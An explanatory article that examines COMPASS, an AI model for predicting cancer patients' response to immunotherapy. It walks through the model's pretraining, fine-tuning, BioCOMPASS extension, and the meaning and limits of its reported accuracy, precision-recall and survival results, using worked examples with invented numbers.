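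The software returns slightly different numbers of values, 133 at the signature level and 44 at the concept level. According to Consultant360, the 44 are the 43 biological concepts plus a token for the cancer type. A token is one item in the model's input, with its own vector, like each gene. The same token would also account for the 133rd value at the signature level. Hashim and colleagues describe all 44 as biological concepts, but one only records which cancer the patient has.

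Information from the genes must pass through the concepts to reach the classifier, a design called a concept bottleneck. Two patients with identical concept scores therefore get the same prediction, even if their tumours' gene expression differs. If a gene affects response in a way that none of the concepts can capture, that information is lost.

The bottleneck makes it possible to list the concept scores behind a prediction. The version of the tool on the older Zitnik Lab page outputs the highest-ranking concepts alongside the predicted class. But attention mixes information between genes before COMPASS calculates the concepts, so a "B cell" score can reflect genes unrelated to B cells. This is one reason to question whether the concepts measure what they are named after.

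### From concepts to a probability

The classifier turns the concept scores into the probabilities of response and non-response. In its simplest form, it would give each score a weight, as the last step of NetBio does. Suppose only three concepts matter and the starting value is −0.7.

| Concept | Weight | First tumour | Second tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer T cells | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| TGF-β signalling | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
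| B cells | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Weighted sum, with starting value** | | **−0.10** | **−1.22** |
| **Probability of response** | | **48%** | **23%** |

TGF-β is a family of proteins, one of which is encoded by the gene TGFB1. The second tumour has a lower probability of response partly because its T-cell score is lower and partly because the suppressing signal directly reduces that probability.

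The tool uses a cut-off to label each patient as a responder or non-responder. The default is 0.5, but Zitnik Lab's *Immune Compass Tools* suggests about 0.3 for users who want to find more of the responders. The first patient would be labelled a non-responder at 0.5 and a responder at 0.3. Wrongly ruling out a future responder, which happens less often at the lower cut-off, is probably the more harmful error for patients.

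### Pretraining without treatment outcomes

COMPASS's developers trained the model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they used RNA data from 10,184 tumours in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a collection created by the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute. TCGA covers about 11,000 patients and 33 cancer types, according to the Registry of Open Data on AWS, Amazon's catalogue of public data sets.

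The pretraining was self-supervised, meaning the training target came from the gene data and not from labels people had added. It was also contrastive, so the model learned by comparing tumours. Hashim and colleagues specify that it used a triplet loss. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and training changes the model's settings to reduce it.

Each triplet has an anchor, a positive that should resemble the anchor and a negative that should not. In its general form, the loss is:

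loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin)

Here d is the distance between two vectors. If the anchor is at (2, 1) and the negative at (5, 5), they are 3 apart in one direction and 4 in the other, so the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. The margin sets how much further away the negative must be than the positive. These examples use a margin of 1:

| Position of the negative | Distance to positive | Distance to negative | Loss |
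|---|---|---|---|
| Much further away than the positive | 2 | 5 | max(0, −2) = 0 |
| Slightly further away | 2 | 2.5 | max(0, 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Closer than the positive | 2 | 1 | max(0, 2) = 2 |

In the first case, the model already separates the tumours well enough, so training changes nothing. In the second, the positive is closer than the negative, but the gap is too small. Training might move the positive to a distance of 1.4 and the negative to 2.6, reducing the loss to 0.

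With its example settings, the software processes tumours in batches of 128 and goes through the whole data set 20 times. For 10,184 tumours, that makes 80 batches per pass and 1,600 rounds of adjustment in total.

Hashim and colleagues don't describe how COMPASS chooses its positives and negatives. One common method is to make the positive by slightly altering the anchor's data, for instance by adding random noise, and to use a different tumour as the negative. The model then learns to ignore small measurement errors while keeping real differences between tumours.

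The choice of negatives affects what the model learns. If most negatives came from other types of cancer, the encoder could reduce the loss just by telling skin from kidney tissue, which would not help a doctor predict which of two melanoma patients will respond. If more negatives came from the same type of cancer, tissue differences would help less, and the encoder would be more likely to learn differences in the tumours' immune cells.

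The software's pretraining function takes only a table of cancer codes and gene activity. It has no input for whether a patient responded to an ICI, or even took one. Only the fine-tuning function takes response labels. Press accounts blur what pretraining involved. According to the announcement on ecancer, COMPASS used the TCGA data to learn which gene activity went with response to different ICIs. LabMedica's *Interpretable AI Tool Improves Prediction of Immunotherapy Response* describes it in much the same way.

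COMPASS learned from the treatment outcomes of 1,133 patients, only 346 of whom responded. Press accounts make it sound as if it learned from more than 10,000 outcomes. Pretraining can give the model a better description of tumours in general, but everything it learns about who responds to an ICI comes from those 1,133 patients.

The description may also not fully fit patients on ICIs. Most TCGA samples come from primary tumours, where the cancer began, while many patients on ICIs have cancer that has spread and have already had other treatments. Liang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may not fully correct for such differences when a new cohort's mix of immune cells differs from that of the TCGA tumours.

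### A different way to pretrain

IC2Bert, a model from the US National Institutes of Health, also predicts response to ICIs, but its first training stage differs from that of COMPASS. Park, Kim and Jiang (2025) sorted gene activity into levels, hid some of them and trained a transformer to predict the hidden levels from the other genes. They used RNA data from ICI cohorts instead of TCGA and, as with COMPASS, no response labels at this stage.

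The model recovered about 95 percent of the hidden values when there were four levels, but only around 20 percent when there were 128. The harder pretraining task didn't produce a clearly better predictor of treatment response. After fine-tuning, the four-level version had a slightly higher average AUC, 0.781 compared with 0.750, but the results varied so much between cohorts and repeats that this gap may not mean much.

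Park and colleagues also tested IC2Bert without fine-tuning it on the target cohort, and its average AUC was 0.518, barely better than guessing. When they fine-tuned it on 80 percent of each cohort and tested it on the rest, it scored 0.781. This suggests that pretraining alone is of little use for prediction. IC2Bert might not score 0.781 at a new hospital, because in this test it had already trained on other patients from the same cohort. COMPASS's leave-one-cohort-out test is harder in this respect.

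### Fine-tuning on patients with known outcomes

In the second stage, the developers trained COMPASS on patients from 16 cohorts whose response to an ICI was known. The software adjusts the model so that its predicted probabilities of response match the known outcomes more closely. The software has three training modes, which differ in how much of the model can change.

| Mode | Parts that change | Parts that stay fixed |
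|---|---|---|
| Full (FFT) | Encoder, signature and concept layers, classifier | None |
| Partial (PFT) | Signature and concept layers, classifier | Encoder |
| Linear (LFT) | Classifier | Encoder, signature and concept layers |

Hashim and colleagues describe partial fine-tuning as freezing the encoder and training the concept bottleneck and classifier. Liang and colleagues call the linear version "linear probing", which normally means training only a simple classifier on top of a fixed model. Full fine-tuning normally means that every weight can change. The table uses these standard meanings for the linear and full modes.

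A small cohort has too little data to set many parameters reliably. A linear classifier that turns 44 scores into two outputs has 90 parameters, made up of 44 × 2 weights and two starting values. A transformer encoder usually has hundreds of thousands or more. With 26 patients, full fine-tuning could easily match every outcome through a coincidence, such as three responders' samples having been stored longer, and the model would then fail on new patients.

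Even 90 numbers are a lot for 26 patients, so linear fine-tuning reduces this danger without removing it. The new classifier also can't distinguish between two tumours if the pretrained model gives them the same concept scores, even when only one responds. Partial fine-tuning has a better chance of separating them because it can change how the signatures and concepts are calculated. But the training optimises only for correct predictions of response, so a concept may stop matching the biology it is named after.

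The developers' advice on when to use the linear mode has changed. An earlier edition of PyPI's *COMPASS* recommended it for fewer than 50 patients, and the newer one recommends it for fewer than 30. Neither edition gives a reason for its limit. Four of the eight cohorts that Hashim and colleagues obtained had between 26 and 49 samples, so all four fall below the old limit but only the smallest falls below the new one.

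This advice is mainly for hospitals and researchers with their own data. The developers pooled cohorts, so they had many more patients for fine-tuning than a small study would. Another group can start from the pretrained model, or from one the developers have already fine-tuned, and train it further on data from its own patients. In the software's example, the user takes a model that was fine-tuned without a particular melanoma cohort and trains it on that cohort, in batches of 16 patients for up to 100 passes.

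Data from more patients should still help, whichever mode a team uses. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned IC2Bert on growing numbers of patients, starting from two, its AUC rose across their cohorts.

### The drug is missing from the input

COMPASS has no input for the drug a patient will take, or for age, sex, cancer stage or earlier treatment. The same COMPASS model therefore gives the melanoma patient the same probability of responding to nivolumab alone as to nivolumab with ipilimumab, even though patients in melanoma trials responded more often to the combination than to a PD-1 drug alone.

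This limits Zitnik's claim in Harvard's announcement that the researchers can identify "who would be most likely to respond to a particular ICI". The public models can rank patients who will all take the same drug, but a single model can't compare two ICIs for one patient. A team could fine-tune a separate model for each drug, but each model would be trained on fewer patients.

Hashim and colleagues, at the University of York, built an extended version called BioCOMPASS to deal with this. They kept COMPASS's encoder and concepts and added a treatment gate, which scales each concept score up or down relative to the others according to the drug's target. The gate has this formula:

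g = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · e + b₁) + b₂)

c′ = c ⊙ g

The vector e represents the treatment, such as a PD-1 drug, a CTLA-4 drug or a combination. The model learns W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ during training. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result, g, is a list of 44 gate values. The model multiplies each concept score in c by its own gate value (⊙) and passes the results, c′, to the classifier.

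For one concept, suppose W₁ · e + b₁ is 0.9 for a PD-1 drug and −0.3 for a CTLA-4 drug. ReLU keeps the 0.9 and changes the −0.3 to 0. If W₂ is 2 and b₂ is −0.4, multiplying by W₂ and adding b₂ gives 1.4 and −0.4, which σ turns into gate values of 0.80 and 0.40. For the same tumour, a concept score of 1.5 becomes 1.2 with the PD-1 drug and 0.6 with the CTLA-4 drug, so the concept has half as much influence on the CTLA-4 prediction.

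The gate is a modest change. Its 44 values depend only on the treatment, so everyone on the same type of drug gets the same ones. The values also can't be negative, so with a simple linear classifier, a concept that favours response to one drug could count for less with another, but it couldn't count against response.

The training data make it hard for the gate to isolate the effect of a drug. Among the eight cohorts, the only two treated with atezolizumab were also the only ones with bladder or kidney cancer. The one cohort listed under ipilimumab had 41 samples, all from melanoma. If patients on atezolizumab respond differently, the reason could be the drug, the cancer or the way a laboratory handled the samples, and the gate can pick up any of these.

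BioCOMPASS has three other additions, which use existing biological measurements to guide training:

- **Pathway consistency** makes the encoder's output predict 42 separately calculated scores for pathways related to CTLA-4 and PD-1. The loss grows with the square of each error, so an error of 2 counts four times as much as an error of 1.
- **Concept alignment** pushes the concept scores to agree with outside estimates, such as the amount of each cell type in the tumour.
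- **Auxiliary tasks** make the concepts predict TIDE, a signature of resistance to PD-1 drugs called IPRES, and broad immune categories of tumour.

These additions need extra data only during training. A doctor using the finished model would need the patient's gene activity and cancer type, as with COMPASS, plus the planned treatment. Hashim and colleagues report that BioCOMPASS beat their re-run of COMPASS on most measures.

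### What other researchers can use

Anyone can install the COMPASS software, and the older Zitnik Lab page lists it under the MIT licence, which allows anyone, including companies, to use and modify it for free. The developers also run a website where users can get predictions or concept scores without installing anything. In tests by Liang and colleagues, COMPASS scored each of three cohorts in under 30 seconds.

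Several trained versions are available to download, including the pretrained model, a model fine-tuned on all 16 cohorts, and models that each leave out one cohort. A fair test on one of the 16 cohorts needs the model that leaves that cohort out, because the all-cohort model has already been trained on those patients. The older Zitnik Lab page makes it easier to choose the wrong file, because it describes "pft_leave_Gide" as fine-tuned on the Gide melanoma cohort. The file's name, and the folder of leave-one-cohort-out models it sits in, indicate that this model leaves the Gide cohort out.

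In August 2026 the lab checked a copy of the all-cohort model in a safer file format. On a sample from the Gide cohort, the probabilities and all 44 concept scores matched the original exactly. This confirms that the conversion worked, but the lab notes that it isn't evidence of clinical accuracy.

The developers have also published notebooks for pretraining a model from scratch and fine-tuning it in each of the three modes. The pretraining example uses the 2,475-gene subset, so someone who runs it unchanged gets a smaller model than the published one. According to the instructions, results can also vary with the hardware and the random starting weights.

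The patients' data are harder to obtain than the software. Hashim and colleagues found that COMPASS's developers listed the original studies but did not supply the cohort data, so other teams had to request the data from those studies. Hashim's team had trouble getting access and used eight cohorts already available through CRI iAtlas, an online portal for cancer immunology data. The instructions for version 2.0.4 describe an archive with gene activity and response labels for all 1,133 patients, but they don't specify who may download it. Without that archive, a team repeating the full 16-cohort test must still request any non-public data from the original studies.

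## The developers' tests on patients left out of training

COMPASS's developers fine-tuned and tested the model on the same 1,133 patients, working in rounds so that it never predicted the outcome of a patient it had already trained on. By the study's definition, 346 of the patients (30.5 percent) responded and 787 (69.5 percent) did not, according to Consultant360. The Pharma Letter reports that the patients took six ICIs between them, and some took a combination.

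### The 16 cohorts

The cohorts vary greatly in size. Hashim and colleagues list the eight they could obtain, which cover four of the seven cancers.

| Cancer | Drug | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | Atezolizumab | 298 |
| Kidney | Atezolizumab | 247 |
| Melanoma | Nivolumab | 121 |
| Melanoma | Nivolumab | 73 |
| Melanoma | Nivolumab | 49 |
| Stomach | Pembrolizumab | 45 |
| Melanoma | Ipilimumab | 41 |
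| Melanoma | Pembrolizumab | 26 |

These add up to 900. If the developers used the same samples, the other eight cohorts had only 233 patients in total, an average of about 29. Some had fewer than 20. In a cohort of 20, one patient changes the accuracy by five percentage points, so chance can make a single cohort's result look very good or very bad.

The bladder and kidney cohorts would make up almost half of all the patients, but their influence on the results depends on whether the developers averaged over cohorts or over patients. If a model is right for 60 percent of the 300 patients in one cohort and 80 percent of the 20 in another, its average accuracy is 70 percent over cohorts but 61 percent over patients (196 of 320). Consultant360 reports an "average accuracy" for COMPASS without specifying which kind.

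### Leaving out one cohort at a time

The main test was a leave-one-cohort-out test. For the smallest cohort in the table, it works like this:

1. The developers set aside the 26 melanoma patients.
2. They fine-tune the pretrained model on the 1,107 patients in the other 15 cohorts.
3. The model predicts the response of each of the 26 patients, and the developers compare the predictions with what happened.
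4. They go back to the pretrained model, set aside a different cohort and repeat the process until every cohort has had its turn.

Leaving out a whole cohort is a harder test than splitting all the patients at random. A random split puts patients from the same laboratory in both the training and test groups, so a model could score well by picking up batch effects that correlated with response there. Leaving out the whole cohort prevents this. It also resembles using COMPASS at a new hospital, whose patients weren't in its training data. IC2Bert's performance fell to near guessing on cohorts it wasn't fine-tuned on, which shows how much difference leaving out a cohort can make.

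The developers' software includes 22 earlier methods for comparison, and Hashim and colleagues describe each one. Some use the activity of a single gene, such as the one for PD-1, PD-L1 or CTLA-4. Many average the activity of a group of genes typical of one kind of cell, such as killer T cells or fibroblasts. The software also includes TIDE, IMPRES, NetBio and two ways of scoring an 18-gene T-cell signature.

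A signature produces a score, not a prediction of response. The software's documentation on PyPI suggests using these scores to build a logistic regression, as Hashim's team did. With the regression, an earlier method can also learn from patients with known outcomes.

Some of the 22 rival methods may differ from their original versions. Hashim and colleagues describe the software's version of IMPRES as adding up ratios between paired genes, whereas the original adds up points. If this is literally true, one very large ratio could outweigh the other 14 pairs, which can't happen in the original. The change could have weakened IMPRES and made COMPASS look better by comparison, but it could also have helped IMPRES.

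The 22 methods don't include PD-L1 staining or tumour mutational burden, which hospitals already use. The activity of the PD-L1 gene is related to staining but can't replace it. The comparison therefore shows how COMPASS performs against other RNA-based methods, but it doesn't measure how much COMPASS would add to the tests already available.

The partially fine-tuned and linear versions of COMPASS gave the best overall results. Compared with the second-best methods, Consultant360 reports, they improved three measures:

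| Measure | Gain over the next best |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 8.5% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 15.7% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 12.3% |

Harvard publicised the accuracy figure, but it is the hardest of the three to interpret.

### What accuracy hides

Of COMPASS's 1,133 patients, 346 responded. Predicting that nobody responds would be correct for the other 787, which is 69.5 percent accuracy, but would miss every responder. The same rule was 70 percent accurate for the ten invented patients.

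The next table compares this rule with two invented models, applied to the same numbers of responders and non-responders.

| Prediction method | Responders found (of 346) | Non-responders wrongly predicted to respond (of 787) | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 0 | 0 | 787 | 69.5% |
| Cautious model | 40 | 20 | 807 | 71.2% |
| Balanced model | 230 | 210 | 807 | 71.2% |

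The cautious and balanced models are equally accurate, but the cautious model misses 306 responders and the balanced model misses 116. If doctors withheld the drug from everyone with a negative prediction, the cautious model would do far more harm. Both models are less than two percentage points more accurate than simply predicting that nobody will respond, even though the balanced model finds two-thirds of the responders.

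Hashim and colleagues also tried standard machine-learning methods on their eight cohorts, including a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On left-out cohorts, the forest's average accuracy was 66.5 percent, but its F1 score was below 1 percent. F1 combines the share of responders a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, so the forest found almost no responders. All 22 earlier methods were less accurate, at between 43.7 and 65.6 percent, but they were more useful, with F1 scores between about 30 and 48 percent.

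Beating the next-best method on accuracy doesn't prove that COMPASS beats the rule that nobody responds, because the next-best method may itself do worse than that rule. COMPASS's own accuracy would help, but Harvard's announcement and Consultant360 give only the gain over the next-best method. Hashim and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 65 percent from the 2025 preprint of the COMPASS study, for cohorts with fewer than 20 patients. That is below the rule's 69.5 percent, but the small cohorts may have had a higher share of responders than the rest, which would lower the rule's accuracy there.

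### Precision-recall area

Precision is the share of predicted responders who respond. Recall is the share of all responders that the model finds. The cautious model has a precision of 67 percent (40 of 60) and a recall of 12 percent (40 of 346). The balanced model has a precision of 52 percent and a recall of 66 percent.

Lowering a model's cut-off adds patients to the predicted responders. Recall then rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, and the area under it is roughly the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 100 percent.

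The ten invented patients used earlier to explain AUC can illustrate the calculation. The responders, A, C and F, ranked first, third and sixth by score.

| Cut-off just low enough to include | Predicted responders | Actual responders among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| F | 6 | 3 | 50% | 100% |

The average of the three precisions is 0.72, where a perfect ranking would score 1. If C and the non-responder B swapped places, the precision-recall area would rise from 0.72 to 0.83, or 15 percent, while the AUC would rise by 6 percent. The precision-recall area rises more because it gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of the list, among the patients a doctor would be most confident about treating.

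Unlike AUC, this measure has no fixed score for guessing. In a large group, guessing scores about the same as the share of responders, which would be 0.31 for all of COMPASS's patients together. In a small group, guessing scores higher on average. With three responders among ten patients, random rankings average 0.45, because a responder ranked near the top by luck raises the score a lot. An area of 0.5 could therefore be much better than guessing in one cohort but barely better in another.

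The 15.7 percent gain is still probably the most informative of the three. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, so the developers couldn't have produced it by choosing a convenient one. It is also harder to achieve from cancer type alone. A model that is given the cancer type, as COMPASS is, can improve its accuracy by predicting non-response for nearly everyone with a cancer that rarely responds. But if everyone in a cohort has the same cancer, the model can't use cancer type to rank one patient above another.

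### Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the four possible results of a yes-or-no prediction. True positives (TP) are the responders a model finds, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. True negatives (TN) are the non-responders it identifies correctly, and false positives (FP) are those it wrongly predicts will respond. The formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

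A perfect set of predictions scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and predictions that are always wrong score −1. For the balanced model, the calculation is:

(230 × 577 − 210 × 116) / √(440 × 346 × 787 × 693) = 0.38

The cautious model has an MCC of 0.19, half the other model's score, although their accuracy is the same. MCC is undefined for the rule that nobody responds, because the top and bottom of the fraction used to calculate it are both 0. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, warns that this can happen when two of the four counts are zero.

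*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC because a model scores highly only if it does well in all four categories.

MCC still depends on the cut-off, as accuracy does, and changing the cut-off can improve one while worsening the other. In an example from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), raising one model's cut-off from 0.304 to 0.5 increased its accuracy from 67.8 to 73.7 percent but reduced its MCC from 0.333 to 0.308. COMPASS led on accuracy, MCC and the precision-recall area, so a lucky cut-off is unlikely to fully explain its lead.

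### Relative gains or percentage points

Consultant360 doesn't specify whether the three gains are relative or in percentage points, and Harvard's announcement doesn't specify this for the 8.5 percent figure either.

The difference matters most for MCC, because its values are often low. The next table shows the result under each reading, using invented scores for the next-best method.

| Measure | Next-best method | COMPASS, relative gain | COMPASS, gain in points |
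|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-recall area | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| MCC | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Raising the MCC from 0.20 to 0.22 would hardly matter to a doctor, while raising it to 0.32 would be a real improvement. COMPASS is ahead under either interpretation, but readers need the scores themselves to tell whether its lead is large.

The phrase "second-best-performing methods" also doesn't make clear whether the same rival came second on every measure, or whether the same version of COMPASS always came first. If the developers used the better of the two versions each time, the comparison would slightly favour COMPASS, because the better of two results is more likely to be high by chance than a single result.

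### Training on one cohort and predicting another

The developers also trained models on one cohort and tested them on another. Pairing each of the 16 cohorts with the other 15 gave 240 tests. The linear version of COMPASS succeeded in 163 of them (68 percent), the partially fine-tuned version in 155 (65 percent), and the best earlier method in 130 (54 percent).

The linear version's slight advantage here makes sense, because a model trained on one cohort may have data from only a few dozen patients. The linear version's 163 successes are some evidence that the concept scores from pretraining contain information about response.

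"Success" meant that a model's accuracy on the target cohort was higher than a "reference accuracy", which Consultant360 does not define. The natural choice would be the accuracy of always predicting the cohort's more common outcome, because a model that beats it has learned something useful about the patients. If the reference were 50 percent, predicting that nobody responds would count as a success in every cohort where most patients did not respond, and 163 successes would be much less impressive.

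Counting successes also ignores their size. In a cohort where 18 of 26 patients did not respond, predicting no response for everyone would be right 18 times, so a model with 19 correct predictions would count as a success, just like one with 26. The 240 tests are also not independent, because each cohort is the target in 15 of them. COMPASS's lead of 33 successes could come from as few as three target cohorts on which it happened to do well. Reporting the lead for each target cohort separately would be fairer.

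Even the best version failed in 77 tests, almost a third of the total. Such failures may be expected when the training cohort is small or has a different cancer from the patients being tested, but they are a reason for caution at any hospital that plans to train COMPASS on a single set of patients and use the trained model elsewhere.

### Cancers and drugs left out of training

In three further tests, the developers left a whole cancer or type of treatment out of fine-tuning. For the lung test, they left out every cohort with lung adenocarcinoma, a common form of non-small cell lung cancer. For the CTLA-4 test, they fine-tuned COMPASS only on patients taking PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs, and for the combination test, only on patients taking a single ICI. Consultant360 reports that the partially fine-tuned version was 76.5 percent accurate on lung adenocarcinoma. It also reports results for the other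 two tests, but doesn't give response rates for any of the three.

The last column below gives the response rate at which predicting that no patient will respond would be as accurate as COMPASS. At lower response rates, that prediction would be more accurate.

| Test group | COMPASS accuracy | Break-even response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| CTLA-4 drug | 70.8% | 29.2% |
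| Combination of ICIs | 85.3% | 14.7% |

COMPASS was 76.5 percent accurate for lung cancer, but how good that is depends on how many of the tested patients responded. According to Mass General, only one in five patients with non-small cell lung cancer responds to a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug. At that rate, predicting that no patient will respond would be 80 percent accurate and would beat COMPASS. But in the pooled pembrolizumab trials of PD-L1-positive lung cancer, the same prediction would have been right for only 57 percent of patients. If COMPASS's lung patients were more like those, 76.5 percent would be a strong result for a cancer left out of fine-tuning.

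The CTLA-4 figure is just as uncertain. Harvard's range of 10 to 40 percent for responses to ICIs would put the rule's accuracy between 60 and 90 percent, and 70.8 percent is well inside that range. The ipilimumab cohort in Hashim's table is a melanoma cohort, as are four of the other seven, which were treated with PD-1 drugs. If the developers tested on the same ipilimumab patients, COMPASS had already trained on many people with the same cancer, so the test differed less from its training than it might seem to.

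The combination result looks the best of the three. If these patients responded as often as those who took ipilimumab plus nivolumab in melanoma trials, the best simple rule, predicting that everyone responds, would be right for 50 to 60 percent of them. An accuracy of 85.3 percent would be far above that.

The number of patients also matters, and Consultant360 doesn't give it. For example, 29 correct predictions out of 34 would be 85.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 94 percent. A larger group could give the same percentage with much less uncertainty.

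The four counts from the MCC formula would resolve most of this, because they give each test's response rate, precision, recall and number of patients. The accuracy of the earlier methods on the same patients would also help, because a group can be easy to predict. Harvard's announcement on ecancer adds that COMPASS's advantage held across sequencing platforms and biopsy sites, but gives no figures for those comparisons.

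### Choices made after seeing all the cohorts

Even when a cohort is left out of fine-tuning, its patients' outcomes can still influence the model's design. Researchers have to decide how many concepts to use, which layers to train, how long to train them and where to put the cut-off. If they try several designs and keep the one with the best results across all 16 cohorts, they have chosen the model using the same outcomes they then test it on.

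The effect can be as large as the differences between methods. Suppose 20 designs all have a true accuracy of 65 percent, and luck shifts each measured result independently, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of the 20 will score almost 69 percent on average, but it would average 65 percent on new patients.

A standard way to limit this is to choose the design in each round using only the 15 training cohorts, for instance by leaving those out one at a time as well. Researchers then use the sixteenth cohort once, to measure the result. Neither Harvard's announcement nor Consultant360 describes how the developers chose COMPASS's design, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead could come from those choices.

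Information from a test cohort can also enter a model through published research, as may have happened with the TGF-β signalling concept. Hashim and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mariathasan and colleagues of bladder cancer patients on atezolizumab, which linked TGF-β to the exclusion of T cells and to weaker responses. Its patients appear to be the bladder cohort in the table. A designer who had read that study would have a good reason to include TGF-β in the model. Leaving the bladder cohort out of fine-tuning would not undo that decision, and the concept might look more useful in that cohort than in new patients.

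The same problem can favour the earlier methods. A signature has an unfair advantage when the developers test it on any of the 16 cohorts that was used to build or refine it. COMPASS may therefore have outperformed some methods that had this advantage.

A better check is to stop changing the model and then test it on cohorts that played no part in its design. Liang and colleagues did this with three cohorts outside the 16, and COMPASS mostly performed near or below chance.

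## Survival in a bladder cancer trial

COMPASS's developers also checked whether the patients it predicted would respond lived longer. This was a useful second check because they had trained the model only on tumour shrinkage. They used data from a phase 2 trial of the PD-L1 drug atezolizumab, which they had left out of training. All the patients in the trial had advanced urothelial carcinoma, a cancer of the lining of the bladder and the rest of the urinary tract.

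Consultant360 doesn't name the trial it describes, but the description fits IMvigor210, and Zitnik Lab lists a version of COMPASS whose file name refers to leaving out that trial. Roche, which helped develop COMPASS, makes atezolizumab and sponsored IMvigor210.

### The patients and their samples

IMvigor210 was a single-arm trial, so every patient received atezolizumab, given by infusion at 1,200 mg every three weeks. Patients in the first of its two groups had not yet been treated for advanced cancer and were not fit enough for cisplatin, the standard chemotherapy. Patients in the second group had cancer that had grown despite chemotherapy with cisplatin or a similar platinum drug. The results below come from *Atezolizumab monotherapy for metastatic urothelial carcinoma* (Rosenberg, Galsky and colleagues, 2024).

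| | Untreated group | Platinum-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 119 | 310 |
| Complete or partial response | 23.5% | 16.5% |
| Median survival | 16.3 months | 7.9 months |
| Alive at one year | 58.1% | 36.9% |

*Atezolizumab in patients with locally advanced and metastatic urothelial carcinoma* (Rosenberg, Hoffman-Censits and colleagues, 2016) described the platinum-treated patients in more detail. Their median age was 66, 78 percent were men, and 31 percent had cancer in the liver. Each patient had to supply a preserved tumour sample before joining. The sample came from surgery for 215 of the 310 patients, and from a biopsy or tissue scraped from the bladder for most of the others. Some samples came from storage, so their RNA may reflect the tumour before chemotherapy rather than when atezolizumab treatment began.

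Hashim and colleagues list 298 samples for the bladder cohort, out of 429 treated patients. The COMPASS survival analysis may have used a slightly different number of samples.

### An 86 to 40 percent split

One year after starting treatment, 86 percent of the predicted responders were alive, compared with 40 percent of the predicted non-responders. The hazard ratio for death was 4.7.

A hazard is the rate at which people die at a given moment, counting only those still alive. A hazard ratio of 4.7 means that predicted non-responders died at 4.7 times the rate of predicted responders, on average over the follow-up. If 1 percent of the surviving predicted responders died in some month, one would expect about 4.7 percent of the surviving predicted non-responders to die that month. The ratio doesn't apply to survival times or total deaths. By one year, 60 percent of predicted non-responders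 and 14 percent of predicted responders had died, a ratio of 4.3, which would move towards 1 as more people in both groups died.

After one year, 86 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other were alive, which implies a hazard ratio of about 6 for that year. A ratio of 4.7 would have left 49 percent of the second group alive (0.86^4.7). The ratio may have fallen after the first year, but a few deaths either way could also explain the mismatch.

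The log-rank test checks whether two groups could have the same underlying death rate. Each time a patient dies, it calculates the chance that the patient would be from a particular group, given how many people in each group were still alive and under observation. The following invented example has five predicted responders and five predicted non-responders.

| Death | Predicted responders alive just before | Predicted non-responders alive just before | Chance that a predicted responder dies | Who died |
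|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | Non-responder |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.56 | Non-responder |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.63 | Responder |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.57 | Non-responder |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | Non-responder |

The chances add up to 2.92 expected deaths among predicted responders, but only one occurred. The test squares the difference and divides it by the variance, which is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the five deaths:

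(1 − 2.92)² / 1.20 = 3.07

This corresponds to a P value of 0.08, meaning that if the death rates were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8 percent of the time.

For COMPASS the P value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in six million, so chance alone would very rarely produce a split this large. The size of the effect is less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the hazard ratio, estimated from the ratio and the P value, is very roughly 2.6 to 8.4.

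Consultant360 doesn't give the size of the two groups, but the survival figures allow a rough estimate. Across the whole trial, about 43 percent of patients were alive at one year. If the rate was the same among the 298, about 6 percent of them, or 18 people, were predicted responders. The real number was probably higher, because COMPASS's developers needed a known response for each patient. In the 2016 report, 47 of the 310 platinum-treated patients had none, presumably in many cases because they died before a scan, and leaving such patients out raises the survival rate. If 50 percent of the 298 were alive at one year, there would be about 65 predicted responders. Under either estimate, most patients were in the group with the worse prediction, and 40 percent of that group lived at least a year on the drug.

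COMPASS still separated patients much more widely than PD-L1 staining did in the same trial. Among the platinum-treated patients, one-year survival was 49.9 percent for those with the most PD-L1 on their immune cells and around 31 percent for the rest. In the untreated group, patients with the most PD-L1 did slightly worse than the others. A wide gap may have been easier to get if COMPASS picked out a smaller and more extreme group, but 46 percentage points is large for this field.

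### Patients who would have lived longer anyway

Patients who lived longer on atezolizumab may have benefited from the drug, or they may have been healthier to begin with. A model could produce the 86 to 40 split by identifying the healthier patients.

Patients in the trial differed in many ways that a model could detect. In the 2016 report, 5 percent of patients with liver metastases responded, compared with 19 percent of those without. Among patients with no limits on their daily activity, 25 percent responded, but only 8 percent of those with some limits did. Liver metastases and poor general health also shorten survival on other treatments.

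COMPASS doesn't receive this information directly, but the RNA could reflect some of it. A biopsy from the liver contains some liver cells, for example, and the genes active in them would reveal the location. Suppose one-year survival is 50 percent without liver metastases and 10 percent with them. If 95 percent of predicted responders and 60 percent of predicted non-responders have no liver metastases, survival would be 48 percent in the first group and 34 percent in the second. The groups would differ by 14 percentage points even if the model had learned nothing about the drug.

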